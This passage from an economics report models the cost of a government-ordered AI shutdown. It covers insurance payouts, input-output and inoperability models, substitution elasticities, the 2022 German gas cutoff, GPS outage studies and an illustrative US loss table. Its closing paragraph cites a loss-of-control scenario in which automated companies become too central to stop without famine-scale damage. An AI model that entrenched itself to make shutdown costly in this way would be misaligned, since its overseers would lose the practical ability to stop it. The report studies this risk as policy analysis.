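Some newer policies avoid the problem of having to prove losses. According to Carrier Management (2026), AIG launched one in August 2026 that pays a predetermined amount for cloud outages, using a formula based on downtime and its potential financial impact. Customers should be paid faster, but the payment may be well above or below their actual losses.

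### Why insured loss is a poor measure of social cost

No single multiple converts an insured loss into a loss for the whole economy. In *Cloud Down*, the total loss from the largest provider's failure is between 5 and 9 times the insured loss, depending on the length of the outage and the waiting period. In Cyberwrite's stress test, it is 10 times the insured loss. In the four-firm example, it is 18 times for the shorter outage and 2.5 times for the longer one. An analyst would need to know the policy terms and levels of cover to choose a multiple, and with that information could estimate the total loss directly.

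Multiplying insured losses to estimate the economic cost may not work for a deliberate shutdown, because there would be no insured loss to multiply if insurers rejected every claim. A policy that covers only attacks and system failures may pay nothing when a provider switches off a working system to comply with an order. Cyber policies also often exclude losses caused by government action, though wordings differ and some exclusions may apply only to orders against the policyholder itself.

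Insurers also limit how much they might have to pay. According to Hinton's *Swiss Re* (2026), the Swiss Re Institute argues that extreme accumulations of cyber losses exceed what private companies can bear. If firms rely more on AI, insurers may lower coverage limits and add exclusions. Insured losses could then fall while total losses rise, and anyone using insured losses to track reliance would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

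Many of the people who would bear the cost have no relevant insurance. Households can't claim for the consumer surplus they lose, and a patient who waits longer for a scan has no lost income to claim for. In some cases, though, insured loss overstates the cost to the country. If a retailer's AI ordering system fails and its customers buy from a competitor, the insurer pays for the retailer's lost profit, but the country loses much less because the competitor made the sales.

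Finally, insurers mostly model outages of hours or days. In the four-firm example, all three firms with cover reach their limits within 62 hours, and the insurer pays $2.5 million in total. If the shutdown lasted 30 days and the firms kept losing income at the same rate, they would lose about $130 million. The insurer would still pay $2.5 million, or 2% of the loss, compared with 40% after one day.

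## Tracing losses through the economy with input-output models

An AI shutdown can hurt firms that have never used AI. If a software company can't finish a scheduling program, the factory that ordered it may run late, and so may the dealers who sell the factory's goods. *Cloud Down* calculated each firm's loss from that firm's own sales, so it didn't trace losses from a firm to its customers. Economists trace these losses with input-output models, which start from a table of how much each industry buys from every other.

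### How the table works

The smallest useful input-output table has two industries. This example uses an invented economy divided into software and everything else, with figures in trillions of dollars a year.

| Seller | Sold to software firms | Sold to other firms | Sold to final buyers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Everything else | 1 | 20 | 29 | 50 |
| Value added | 2 | 28 | | |

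Each row of an input-output table shows where an industry's output goes, and each column shows what the industry pays for. Final buyers are mainly households, governments and firms that invest in buildings and equipment. Value added is what an industry has left from its sales after paying its suppliers, and it covers wages, profits and taxes. Value added and sales to final buyers each total $30 trillion, and either sum is GDP. Total output is larger, at $53 trillion, because it counts a program once when the software company sells it and again in the price of whatever the customer makes with it.

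Wassily Leontief, who developed the method in the 1930s, assumed that every industry works to a fixed recipe. For each dollar of output, other firms here use 4 cents of software and 40 cents of each other's goods, while software firms use 33 cents of other firms' goods. These numbers form a matrix (a grid), *A*. If *x* is the list of outputs and *f* the list of sales to final buyers, then

x = Ax + f, which rearranges to x = (I − A)⁻¹f.

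In words, each industry has to produce what firms use up plus what final buyers take. *I* is the identity matrix, which acts like the number 1 in matrix multiplication. The inverse adds up every round of purchases, starting with what firms buy from their suppliers, then what those suppliers buy from theirs, and so on.

Input-output models are well suited to estimating the effects of a fall in demand, which a long AI shutdown would cause. If AI companies cancel $100 billion of new data centers, total output falls by about $177 billion, with $7 billion of the loss in software and $170 billion in the rest of the economy. GDP falls by exactly $100 billion, because the other $77 billion counts the same lost work more than once. Some studies report lost output and others report lost GDP, so anyone comparing them has to check which measure each study uses.

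### When an input goes missing

Most of the damage from a shutdown would come from firms losing an input, and the Leontief model handles this badly. Suppose software output falls by 20%, or $600 billion. The model traces the effect backward to suppliers, as software firms buy less from other firms, which then buy less from each other, and GDP falls by $587 billion. But in the model, other firms still get all the software they need for their production, so final buyers absorb nearly the whole shortage.

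If every customer received 20% less software instead, the fixed recipe would force every firm to cut its output by 20%. GDP would fall by $6 trillion, ten times as much, even though only the distribution of the shortage had changed. Oosterhaven (2025), in *On Math versus Econ in Input-Output Models*, attributes the model's problems with supply shocks to this recipe, which does not allow firms to substitute anything for a missing input.

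In 1958 the economist Ghosh reversed the model so that it follows supply forward, with each industry dividing its output among its customers in fixed shares. The same 20% fall in software output again reduces GDP by $587 billion, but the entire loss now occurs in the software industry. Other firms receive less software but still add their full $28 trillion of value. Oosterhaven objects that this amounts to "new cars without engines". The two GDP losses match because both are calculated from the same table, so the match is not evidence that either is right.

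Estimates of the losses from power cuts can depend heavily on the choice of model. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, a preprint (Sprintson and Oughton, 2025), applies three models to the same American blackouts. For the 2021 Texas blackouts, using data on households that lost power, it estimates indirect losses of $45 million with an inoperability model, $118 million with Leontief and Ghosh combined, and $5.84 billion with a "critical input" model, which cuts every industry by the same percentage as electricity. The highest figure is about 130 times the lowest, so an average across the models is not a useful estimate. Switching to other data on the size of the blackout, such as satellite images of night-time lights, changed each model's result by less than a factor of three. The version published in September (Sprintson and Oughton, 2026) has lower averages, $3.24 billion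 for Texas instead of $4.18 billion, but still finds the results highly sensitive to the choice of model.

### The inoperability model

Risk analysts often use a version that works in percentages. According to *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023), it goes back to Haimes and Jiang in 2001, and Santos and Haimes later extended it to economic losses from crises such as the September 11 attacks. Its central quantity is inoperability, the share of an industry's planned output that it fails to produce. The model is

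q = A\*q + c,

where *q* lists each industry's inoperability, *c* lists the direct losses, and *A\** shows how much of one industry's loss spreads to another. Multiplying each industry's inoperability by its planned output gives the loss in dollars.

As an illustration, suppose AI is fully off for a year in the $30 trillion economy. Software loses 20% of its output directly, plus 5% of whatever percentage the rest of the economy loses. The rest of the economy loses 2% directly, plus 10% of whatever percentage software loses:

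q₁ = 0.20 + 0.05q₂

q₂ = 0.02 + 0.10q₁

Substituting the second equation into the first gives q₁ = 0.201 + 0.005q₁, so software loses 20.2% and the rest of the economy 4.0%. If value added falls in proportion to output, the annual loss is 0.202 × $2 trillion + 0.0402 × $28 trillion, or about $1.53 trillion. The direct effects alone come to $0.96 trillion, so the links between industries add almost 60%.

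Every coefficient in this example is an assumption. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change to the example | Annual loss |
|---|---|
| None | $1.53 trillion |
| The rest loses 2% of software's percentage loss, not 10% | $1.08 trillion |
| The rest loses 50% of software's percentage loss | $3.86 trillion |
| Software loses 50% of the rest's percentage loss, not 5% | $1.62 trillion |
| The rest loses 1% directly, not 2% | $1.25 trillion |

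The loss that software passes to its customers matters most, because the customers are fourteen times as large as the software industry. Any loss they pass back to software hardly matters. An analyst with limited time should therefore study the loss to customers and guess at the rest.

The $0.96 trillion in direct losses assumed here is also high, about six times the $165 billion a year ($660 million per working day) implied by the survey figures on time saved. The survey-based estimate covers only generative AI, though, so it is probably too low for a shutdown of all machine learning. If the direct losses come from asking firms what they would lose, their answers may already include losses from disruptions at their suppliers, which the model would then count twice.

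The published model also defines its terms more narrowly than the example does. *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia* (Orsi and Santos, 2009) defines *c* as a fall in final demand and takes *A\** from the Leontief table. In the two-industry table, the coefficient linking software's loss to the rest of the economy would be 2%, because 2% of other firms' sales go to software firms. That 2% reflects lost customers, while the 10% in the example reflects lost supplies and does not appear in the table.

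Researchers have long disputed the usefulness of the inoperability input-output model. *Return of the inoperability* (Okuyama and Yu, 2019) describes it as very popular in risk management but criticized by input-output researchers. *Reflections on the Inoperability Input-Output Model* (Dietzenbacher and Miller, 2015) argues that it is a straightforward application of the standard model, which means it has the same difficulty with missing inputs. *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model* (Oosterhaven, 2017) adds that it neglects most of a disaster's positive indirect effects and tends to overestimate the negative ones it does cover. In an AI shutdown, temping agencies, call centers and sellers of older software might gain sales, which would offset part of the $1.53 trillion.

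### Stocks and recovery

These equations are static, so they put the loss from a one-day shutdown at a thirtieth of the loss from a thirty-day one, even though firms can get through a day on what they have in stock. Stéphane Hallegatte's adaptive regional input-output (ARIO) model follows an economy through time as firms run short, adapt and rebuild. Hallegatte (2008), *An adaptive regional input-output model*, applied it to Hurricane Katrina and found that total losses reach twice the direct losses once the direct losses pass $200 billion. The results depended most on how far the construction industry could expand and how quickly the economy adapted. In an AI shutdown, the nearest equivalent to builders would be the people and firms who take over the AI's work, such as translators and freelance programmers.

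A later paper on the model, *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity*, adds stocks of goods. It separates inputs that firms can store from essential ones they can't, such as electricity and water, whose scarcity can paralyse the whole economy. In the version the OECD describes, each industry starts with enough inputs to last a set number of days. A factory with five days of parts loses no production if its supplier stops for three days, and loses five days' production if the supplier stops for ten.

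Most AI output, like electricity, can't be stored, since a bank can't run tomorrow's fraud checks today. Some output can be, so an advertising agency with three weeks of finished adverts could lose its image generator for two weeks without missing a deadline. An analyst would have to set the number of days of inventory separately for each use of AI, and might reasonably choose zero for anything that responds to customers in real time.

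Issa et al. (2025) point out that basic input-output models tend to overestimate losses from disasters, and that ARIO lets firms catch up through overtime or change their operations to do without a usual input. Both tactics worked very well after past disasters. Because such a model already accounts for fallback and recapture, an analyst who subtracts them from its result would count them twice.

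The inoperability model has a dynamic version too, which Orsi and Santos give as

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[A\*q(t) + c(t) − q(t)].

*K* sets how quickly each industry adjusts. Suppose a shutdown would deprive a single industry of 20% of its output for 30 days, and *K* is 0.1 per day. The loss climbs gradually towards 20%, then shrinks by a tenth each day after service returns. The output saved during the slow onset exactly equals the output lost during the recovery, so the total loss is six days' output (0.20 × 30) whatever the value of *K*. But a service that stops within seconds has no slow onset. If the analyst holds the loss at 20% from the first day and lets it fade only after service returns, the total rises to 7.8 days' output, 30% more.

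Orsi and Santos applied an extended version of the model to a four-week flu pandemic in Virginia. With 15% of people infected, the expected loss was $4.6 billion, or 1.3% of the state's GDP, and the slowest industries took 63 days after the pandemic to get close to normal. To calculate the direct loss, they gave each industry a figure for its reliance on its workforce, such as 46% for professional services and 4% for real estate, and used it to convert absent workers into lost output. An AI study could use the same method, but it would need figures for each industry's reliance on AI software.

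### Finding AI in the tables

There seems to be no published input-output study of an AI shutdown. Part of the reason is that official tables barely show AI as an industry. A chatbot subscription is counted under a broad category such as software or data processing, and a bank's in-house fraud model appears only as wages and computers. Even a separate row for AI would show only what firms pay for it, which is a poor guide to what they would lose without it. Sprintson and Oughton make this point about electricity, which takes up a small part of many factories' budgets even though they can't run without it.

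The best available template comes from space weather. *C-SWIM* (2026) estimates the economic damage from a solar storm that disables satellites, and gets round the problem by adding a second table, which records how much of each industry's productivity depends on each satellite service. The loss of productivity in an industry is

α = δ₁D₁ + δ₂D₂ + …,

where each *δ* is the industry's dependence on one service and each *D* is the share of that service that has stopped. For AI, suppose 8% of the legal industry's productivity depends on chatbots and 2% on document search. If 90% of chatbot service and all document search stop, the industry loses 9.2% of its productivity (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 1). If the industry adds $730 billion of value a year, that is $184 million a day.

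*C-SWIM* then spreads the losses across 13 industries using official US input-output tables and Ghosh's version of the model. An AI study could copy the first step but should be more careful with the second, because Ghosh's model allows industries to produce without essential inputs, such as cars without engines. With only 13 industries, hospitals and nail salons may also be counted in the same one. The figures for each industry's dependence on AI would have to come from drills and withdrawals of the kind described earlier, and nobody has collected them by industry.

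### Hulten's theorem and why it fails for large losses

A rival approach needs no table at all. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, covers an economy where no firm has the power to set prices. If one industry becomes slightly less productive, total output falls by

percentage fall in total output = (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × percentage fall in its productivity.

The theorem holds however complicated the supply chains are, because prices reflect what every customer would pay for a little more. If firms spend $100 billion on AI in a $30 trillion economy, AI's share is 0.33%. If AI becomes 10% less productive, the economy loses 0.033% of its output, or $10 billion a year.

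The theorem applies only to small changes, so it does not imply that switching off AI entirely would cost $100 billion. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, gives the example of oil, whose sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980 as supplies were disrupted and prices soared. By 1980, a further shock of the same size did four times as much damage as in 1972. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the theorem to large shocks, where the loss also depends on how easily firms can replace the input, how supply chains connect, and how easily production can expand elsewhere. Baqaee and Farhi find that these effects almost triple the estimated loss from the oil shocks of the 1970s.

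The simplest way to allow for them is to assume a constant elasticity of substitution, *s*. If *s* is 2, a 1% rise in the price of AI relative to other inputs leads firms to use about 2% less AI relative to those inputs. When *s* is above 1 and AI accounts for a share *t* of spending, an economy that loses AI entirely keeps

(1 − t)^(1/(s − 1))

of its output. This assumes that the people, chips and electricity that used to provide AI move to other useful work. If they stand idle, the exponent becomes s/(s − 1), which is more realistic for a short shutdown. The table uses the same illustrative $100 billion of spending.

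| Elasticity *s* | Annual loss if AI's resources find other work | Annual loss if they stand idle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 billion (0.33%) | $200 billion (0.67%) |
| 1.1 | $1.0 trillion (3.3%) | $1.1 trillion (3.6%) |
| 1.05 | $1.9 trillion (6.5%) | $2.0 trillion (6.8%) |
| 1.01 | $8.5 trillion (28%) | $8.6 trillion (29%) |

The loss of 5.1% of GDP in the inoperability example corresponds to an *s* of about 1.06 in the middle column. An analyst who finds it hard to judge whether 10% of software's loss would spread to customers will probably find it no easier to judge whether *s* is 1.06 or 1.6.

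At *s* = 1 or below, the formula gives zero output without AI. That can't be true of generative AI over several years, since the United States used hardly any in 2021 and still produced most of what it produces now. It could be roughly true for a week in a particular process, such as handling the insurer's complicated claims. The 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated measures how well extra code replaces reviewing and testing, whereas *s* measures how well other inputs replace AI, so their estimate shouldn't be used for *s*.

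When the elasticity is low, the last small part of AI service is extremely valuable. With *s* at 0.5 and other inputs unchanged, losing half of all AI service reduces output by 0.33%, losing 90% reduces it by 2.9%, and losing 99% reduces it by 25%. Open-weight models on firms' own servers could therefore prevent most of the damage if they kept a tenth of the service running and that tenth went where it was needed most. Exempting a short list of essential uses from a shutdown order could have a similar effect.

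Some direct evidence comes from a study of Belgian manufacturers, described by Baqaee, in which losing 1% of suppliers raised costs per unit by about 0.3%, and the increase lasted for years. If that 1% is a share of spending, it implies an *s* of about 4.3 (1 + 1/0.3). At that rate, permanently losing an AI provider with $30 billion of sales would cost its customers about $9 billion a year. This estimate is a guide only to losing a single provider, because the Belgian firms could usually turn to the lost supplier's competitors. It would greatly understate the cost of losing all AI providers.

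Whatever the elasticity, *t* probably understates AI's importance. It leaves out free chatbots and models that firms build for themselves, which have no sales.

### A forecast that reality tested

Events in Germany in 2022 came close to an experiment on these models. When Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germany was buying 55% of its natural gas from Russia, and the government had to decide whether the country could do without it. On 7 March, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight colleagues forecast that an immediate cutoff would reduce output by 1% to 3% in the first year. Their analysis included a model by Baqaee and Farhi with 30 industries and 40 countries. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12.7%, and Germany's central bank estimated 5.1%.

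The disagreement was largely about the elasticity of substitution. Gas accounted for about 1% of German spending. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) calculates how much output falls when gas is cut by 20% and all other inputs stay the same. With an elasticity of zero, as in Leontief's model, output falls by 20%. At 0.05 it falls by 2.7%, and at 1 by 0.2%. Business leaders who knew that a particular furnace could run only on gas were in effect assuming an elasticity of zero. The elasticity is higher across a whole economy because customers can buy glass from a factory with a different furnace or from another country.

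Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia cut deliveries from June 2022 and stopped them through the main pipeline at the end of August. Between July 2022 and March 2023, German gas use was about 20% below its earlier level, with industry down 26% and households down 17%. GDP still grew by almost 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper cut production by nearly 20%, while the rest of industry declined only slightly. Losses did not cascade through the economy as many had feared. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and imported it from its plants abroad.

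Moll and Schularick helped write the original forecast, so they are evaluating their own work, and GDP figures alone can't settle the matter. The forecasts compared Germany with a hypothetical Germany that still had Russian gas, and nobody knows how fast that economy would have grown. A 12% loss would mean it would have grown by about 12%, which is absurd, but a 2% loss is much harder to distinguish from a 4% loss. The shock was also milder than one of the forecasters' main calculations assumed, because gas use fell by 20% instead of 30%. In a published comment on the paper, the economist James Hamilton agrees with most of it but points out that the simple calculation assumes all workers and machines stay fully employed, which rules out a recession.

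The German case is a good reason to doubt that losing AI would cause large cascades. If energy-intensive firms can lose a fifth of their production with so little effect on their customers, the 10% of its percentage loss that software is assumed to pass on may be too high. In the inoperability example, removing that link brings the total back to $0.96 trillion. The computer chip shortage, which disrupted car and electronics makers, is an exception. In the discussion printed with the paper, Benjamin Harris asked why it had done so much more economic damage than the loss of Russian gas.

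The German result is a poor guide to a complete loss of AI. Germany's gas use fell by only 20%, and the equation that gives a 2.7% loss for that cut gives a 36% loss for a 50% cut and an 87% loss for a 90% cut. Germany also had gas in storage, several months to prepare, and neighbours who used less so that it could have more. A country that shut down AI alone could do what BASF did and import the products of foreign AI, such as finished software or translations, but this would not work in a worldwide shutdown.

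The dispute also showed that affected companies can be unreliable sources on their own losses. BASF had warned that its largest plant might have to close, but later told investors that the plant could run on half its usual gas. In the same printed discussion, Jason Furman, who had worked on the American response to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, recalled an oil executive who told him that sanctions would destroy the company, then assured investors a week later that they would have no effect. Officials who ask large companies what an AI shutdown would cost them could check the answers against what those companies tell their shareholders.

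## Building one estimate and checking published totals

A full estimate of the cost of an AI shutdown combines use, fallback, recapture and knock-on effects into one total. Economists have already done this for satellite navigation. Like AI, it has many users who pay nothing for it, and very different industries depend on it.

### How two governments priced the loss of satellite navigation

*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O’Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), written for a US government agency, estimated that a 30-day GPS failure would cost $30.3 billion, or about $1 billion a day. The range was $16 billion to $35 billion. A failure during spring planting would raise the total to $45.4 billion, because many American farmers steer their machinery by satellite.

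Researchers estimating the cost of a GPS outage began with 16 industries and asked how precise a signal each one needed, what alternatives it had and how large it was. They kept the industries that had gained most from GPS compared with older technology. Shipping had gained almost nothing because a land-based radio system called Loran had already served it well. The outage estimate would therefore have left shipping out, but the Department of Homeland Security paid to add it. Outside the planting season, shipping had the largest estimated loss of any industry, $10.4 billion, because the United States had since switched Loran off. An analyst of AI should therefore choose industries by what they would lose today, which can differ greatly from what they gained by adopting AI.

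The RNT Foundation's *RNTF Commentary* called the study's conclusions "seemingly contradictory" because GPS appeared both crucial and easy to replace. The two findings measure different things. The benefit of GPS is its advantage over the improved Loran people would have had without it, while the cost of an outage depends on the alternatives available when it starts. These amounts can differ widely. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) valued British surveyors' benefit from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), which include GPS, at £127.5 million a year and their loss from a seven-day outage at £526.5 million.

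The estimated loss for the whole UK is £7.6 billion over seven days and £1.4 billion over 24 hours. Emergency services account for 46% of the seven-day loss, mainly because they would struggle to locate callers and direct vehicles. Finance loses nothing, although it needs exact timestamps, because banks and exchanges own clocks that stay accurate for more than a week without a signal.

The update also breaks down why the estimate changed since London Economics' *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017), which put the loss from a five-day outage at £5.2 billion. Lengthening the outage to seven days added £2.1 billion. Wider use added £1.174 billion, but better backup removed £1.171 billion. On the roads, the yearly benefit grew by 71% while the outage loss fell by 14%, partly because drivers had moved to smartphones, which can also find their position from Wi-Fi and phone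 masts. Use of a technology can therefore grow a lot without increasing the cost of losing it.

Of the £5.2 billion in the first study, only £1.7 billion was lost output, according to GeoConnexion. The rest was lost benefits to users, such as time, so it would be wrong to compare the whole sum with GDP. Relative to the size of the economy, the British loss per day is also roughly ten times the American one. The British study covers emergency services and slower traffic for all motorists, while the American one leaves out public safety as an industry and averages over a longer outage.

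Both studies simplified their estimates. For delivery fleets and other tracked vehicles, O'Connor and colleagues started with one month of GPS benefits, $4.2 billion, and subtracted a little because drivers would keep their more economical habits. They expected the true loss to be higher, since some firms have built their whole operation around GPS data. They also estimated each industry's loss as if the other industries were still working, although the same outage would degrade the mobile networks that connect these vehicles to their dispatchers.

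Flytkjær and Sabri came close to ignoring recapture in one example. The port of Dover handles £334 million of goods a day, and they wrote that jamming the signals there for 24 hours could cost the economy up to that amount. But the goods would still be in the queueing lorries, so unless they spoil or the buyers cancel, most of the loss is the cost of a day's delay.

### An illustrative loss of generative AI in the United States

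The same procedure can produce an estimate for AI. Suppose the US government orders every online generative AI service to stop serving American users, without notice. Older machine learning keeps running, and so do open-weight models on firms' own servers. For each sector,

loss = V × a × d × (1 − f) × (1 − r) × k.

*V* is value added over the period, *a* is the share of work hours in which people use AI, and *d* is the share of the value of that work that disappears when staff do it by hand. *f* is the share of the remaining loss that other fallbacks prevent, *r* is the share recaptured afterwards, and *k* is a multiplier for losses at customers and suppliers. Restart costs are added separately.

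The table applies this to a one-month shutdown (21 working days) in a $30 trillion economy. All the figures are illustrative, though some are based on data.

| Sector | *V* | *a* | *d* | *f* | *r* | *k* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, media and telecoms | $134 billion | 16% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | $6.3 billion |
| Professional and business services | $328 billion | 12% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 1.2 | $8.0 billion |
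| Finance and insurance | $185 billion | 10% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 1.3 | $4.3 billion |
| Health care | $193 billion | 6% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1.0 | $2.0 billion |
| Everything else | $1,680 billion | 4% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 1.1 | $12.6 billion |
| Total | $2,520 billion | | | | | | $33.2 billion |

In the first row, people use AI for $21.4 billion of the month's work. If they did that work by hand, $7.5 billion of it would be lost. Switching to open-weight models and older software avoids 30% of that loss, which leaves $5.3 billion. Staff make up a fifth of the remainder after service returns, which leaves $4.2 billion. Late software then costs customers an additional half of that amount. Adding the other sectors and $2 billion of restart costs brings the total to $35 billion.

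Only the first three inputs are based on any measurement. The sectors' value added roughly follows their official shares of GDP. The AI-assisted shares are guesses for each sector, but I chose them to average 6.3%, the AI-assisted share of work hours that US workers reported in the second quarter of 2026. The same survey implies that this work would take 35% longer without AI. People who kept to their normal hours would finish 74% of it (1 ÷ 1.35) and lose 26%, which is the average of *d* in the table. The remaining inputs are assumptions. The experiments and withdrawals described earlier offer some guidance on fallback for coders, but none for hospitals or banks.

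For a one-day shutdown, the estimate assumes that other fallbacks prevent 10% of the loss, staff recapture 60% of the rest, customers are unaffected, and restarting costs $0.1 billion. For a one-year shutdown (250 working days), it assumes that firms avoid half the loss by hiring and reorganising, recapture none of the rest, and spend $10 billion on restarting. It uses the same knock-on effects as the one-month case.

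| | One working day | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.2 billion | $11 billion | $86 billion |
| Central | $0.8 billion | $35 billion | $307 billion |
| High | $2.3 billion | $97 billion | $906 billion |
| Central, as a share of GDP in the period | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The daily loss is highest in the one-month case, because people miss deadlines and there isn't enough time to retrain them. After a one-day shutdown, they can still catch up on most of the work, and over a year they find other ways to do it.

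The next table shows which inputs matter most in the one-month case. It changes one input at a time for all sectors together.

| Input | Central average | Range | One-month loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost when staff work by hand | 26% | 10–60% | $15–79 billion |
| Knock-on losses | 20% | 0–100% | $30–57 billion |
| Saved by other fallbacks | 21% | 60–0% | $19–44 billion |
| AI-assisted share of hours | 6.3% | 4.7–7.9% | $27–44 billion |
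| Recapture | 15% | 40–0% | $25–41 billion |
| Restart costs | $2 billion | $1–10 billion | $34–43 billion |

Setting every input to its worst value would give a loss of $247 billion for the month, and setting every input to its best would give $4 billion. Both results require every error to push the loss in the same direction. For the low and high estimates, I assumed instead that the errors are independent. I took the logarithm of each input's effect on the loss and combined these as the square root of the sum of their squares, with restart costs fixed. The one-day range uses recapture of 90% to 20%, other fallbacks of 40% to zero and knock-on losses of up to 20%. The one-year range uses other fallbacks of 80% to 20%. The remaining inputs keep the ranges in the table.

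Drills in which staff work without AI would therefore improve the one-month estimate much more than further surveys of how many people use it. In the one-day case, recapture matters about as much as the loss from working by hand, because lowering recapture from 90% to 20% multiplies the loss before restart costs by eight.

The central figures could easily be too low, because they treat all AI-assisted work as slowing down rather than stopping. In the earlier illustration, the 5% of assisted hours with no human fallback cost $1.6 billion a day before recapture, twice the entire central estimate. The central estimate also leaves out unsupervised agents, deaths and injuries.

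Households would also lose the value they get from using AI themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' spring survey implies that losing generative AI for a month would cost users about $14.3 billion in consumer surplus. Part of this overlaps with the $35 billion in lost output, because nearly half of these users also use AI for their jobs. If those workers account for 60% of the surplus, and half of the compensation they would want is for help with work, then the overlap is 30% and households' additional loss is about $10 billion. The 60% and the half are illustrative, but a survey could measure both by asking separately about giving up AI at home and at work.

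### Rules against double counting

*Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (Eslamimehr, 2026) models what a company loses when a court orders it to stop using a piece of software, which is close to a shutdown order for one firm. The model divides losses into the smallest useful units, such as one customer's business in one period, and counts each unit under only one heading. It counts lost customers or a delayed product only if the analyst can trace the loss or delay to something the missing software made worse.

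Applied to a national AI shutdown, this principle leads to several rules:

- **Providers' revenue is part of users' gross value.** If an assistant is worth $90 a month to someone who pays $20 for it, the gross loss is $90, and the provider's lost $20 is already in it. An analyst who starts from the user's $70 surplus should add the $20. Either way, if the provider saves $5 on electricity and other resources that are useful elsewhere, the loss to society is $85.
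- **A fall in AI companies' share prices is not lost production.** It reflects investors' expectations about future profits, including profits that will go to competitors instead. If shares fall by $200 billion on the day of an order and recover the next week, the country has not lost and regained $200 billion of goods. The fall may still be useful evidence of how long investors expect the shutdown to last.
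- **Work that staff recapture through overtime is not also lost.** The only cost is the overtime.
- **Knock-on losses count only once.** If firms' own estimates already include trouble at their suppliers, an analyst shouldn't multiply them by *k*.
- **Lost tax revenue and insurance payouts divide up a loss that the total already contains.** A treasury needs to know how much tax it would lose, but GDP includes the income on which people would have paid it.

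Workers' saved time is a harder case. Someone who finishes a report early with AI and spends the afternoon on personal errands produces no extra output. If AI disappears, the employer still gets the report, but the worker loses the free afternoon. The table above counts that time as lost output, while a survey of how much money people would accept to give up AI counts it as lost surplus. Either treatment can be reasonable, but an estimate that uses both counts the same afternoon twice.

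### Checking published totals

Whether a published figure is relevant to an AI shutdown depends partly on what stopped, for how long, and how much of the lost activity people made up afterwards.

Anderson Economic Group, a Michigan firm that estimates the cost of strikes and other disruptions, put the cost of the November 2026 technology outages at over $6 billion, according to CBS News's *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (December 2026). They affected Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, Chase and Apple, and Downdetector logged 6.4 million US reports in a week, according to headlines on Fortune's *Outage* page. The $6 billion figure covers email, banking and flights, and none of the outages was at a major AI model provider, so it can't serve as an estimate of what a week without AI would cost.

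It is also hard to know how precise such a figure is. Anderson Economic Group estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost $1 billion, as Tech Economy reported. Parametrix estimated US losses from it at over $5 billion. For November 2026, Cyberwrite's stress test gave $7.4 billion to $8.5 billion for Microsoft's email outage alone, more than Anderson's $6 billion for the whole series. The figure was higher because Cyberwrite assumed every affected company lost all its income for 24 hours.

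Estimates of the same stoppage can differ widely because they assume different amounts of recapture. During a shortage of air traffic controllers in November 2025, the government ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 airports. Airlines for America's *News Updates* (2025) estimated that a 10% cut would cost the country $285 million to $580 million a day, depending on how many passengers the airlines could move to other flights.

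Surveys of downtime cost per hour are even easier to misuse. Eslamimehr quotes a 2024 survey by the research firm ITIC in which over 90% of mid-size and large firms put the cost of an hour's downtime above $300,000. A firm with 500 employees who each add $180,000 of value a year produces about $45,000 an hour, assuming 2,000 working hours. A loss of $300,000 would be more than six times that. An outage that destroys data or drives away customers can cost that much, but such losses are unlikely to be typical. Uptime Institute, also quoted by Eslamimehr, found that only 54% of significant outages cost more than $100,000 in total. The two surveys are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the different firms and events they covered. Neither measured the loss of an AI tool while the firm's other systems kept working.

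Multiplying an hourly figure by the length of a shutdown adds another error, though economists disagree about its direction. Eslamimehr argues that the result tends to be too low. If work arrives at a steady rate and staff can clear it only slightly faster than it arrives, doubling the length of an outage doubles both the backlog and the time needed to clear it, so total waiting quadruples. In simulations of a bank, a mobile network and an airline using synthetic data, the conventional calculation fell between the 36th and 44th percentiles of possible losses. The Texas power survey found the opposite pattern over the first eight hours, with much of the damage at the start. A customer service desk that has to answer every message probably resembles Eslamimehr's model, while a programmer whose agent stops mid-job is closer to the Texas pattern.

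Calculators for internet shutdowns, such as the one run by the monitoring group NetBlocks, estimate the cost from the size of a country's economy, how much of it is digital, and how long the shutdown lasts. They give journalists a quick figure when a government cuts off the internet, but the same method would overstate the cost of an AI shutdown. If an analyst replaced the digital share with the 6.3% of US work hours that involve AI, a one-day shutdown would appear to cost about $7.6 billion, more than nine times the central estimate above. The calculation treats all AI-assisted work as lost, although people could still do most of it by hand, and it leaves out recapture.

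*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, gives the largest published estimate of the cost of one shutdown, $16.7 trillion. The estimate is based on a scenario by the AI researchers Critch and Russell, in which automated companies become so central to production that physically stopping them leads at best to "decades of economic dislocation, deprivation, and possibly famine". Stix and colleagues assumed a loss on the scale of the Great Depression, when world GDP fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932. A 15% loss from today's world GDP of $111.3 trillion is $16.7 trillion.

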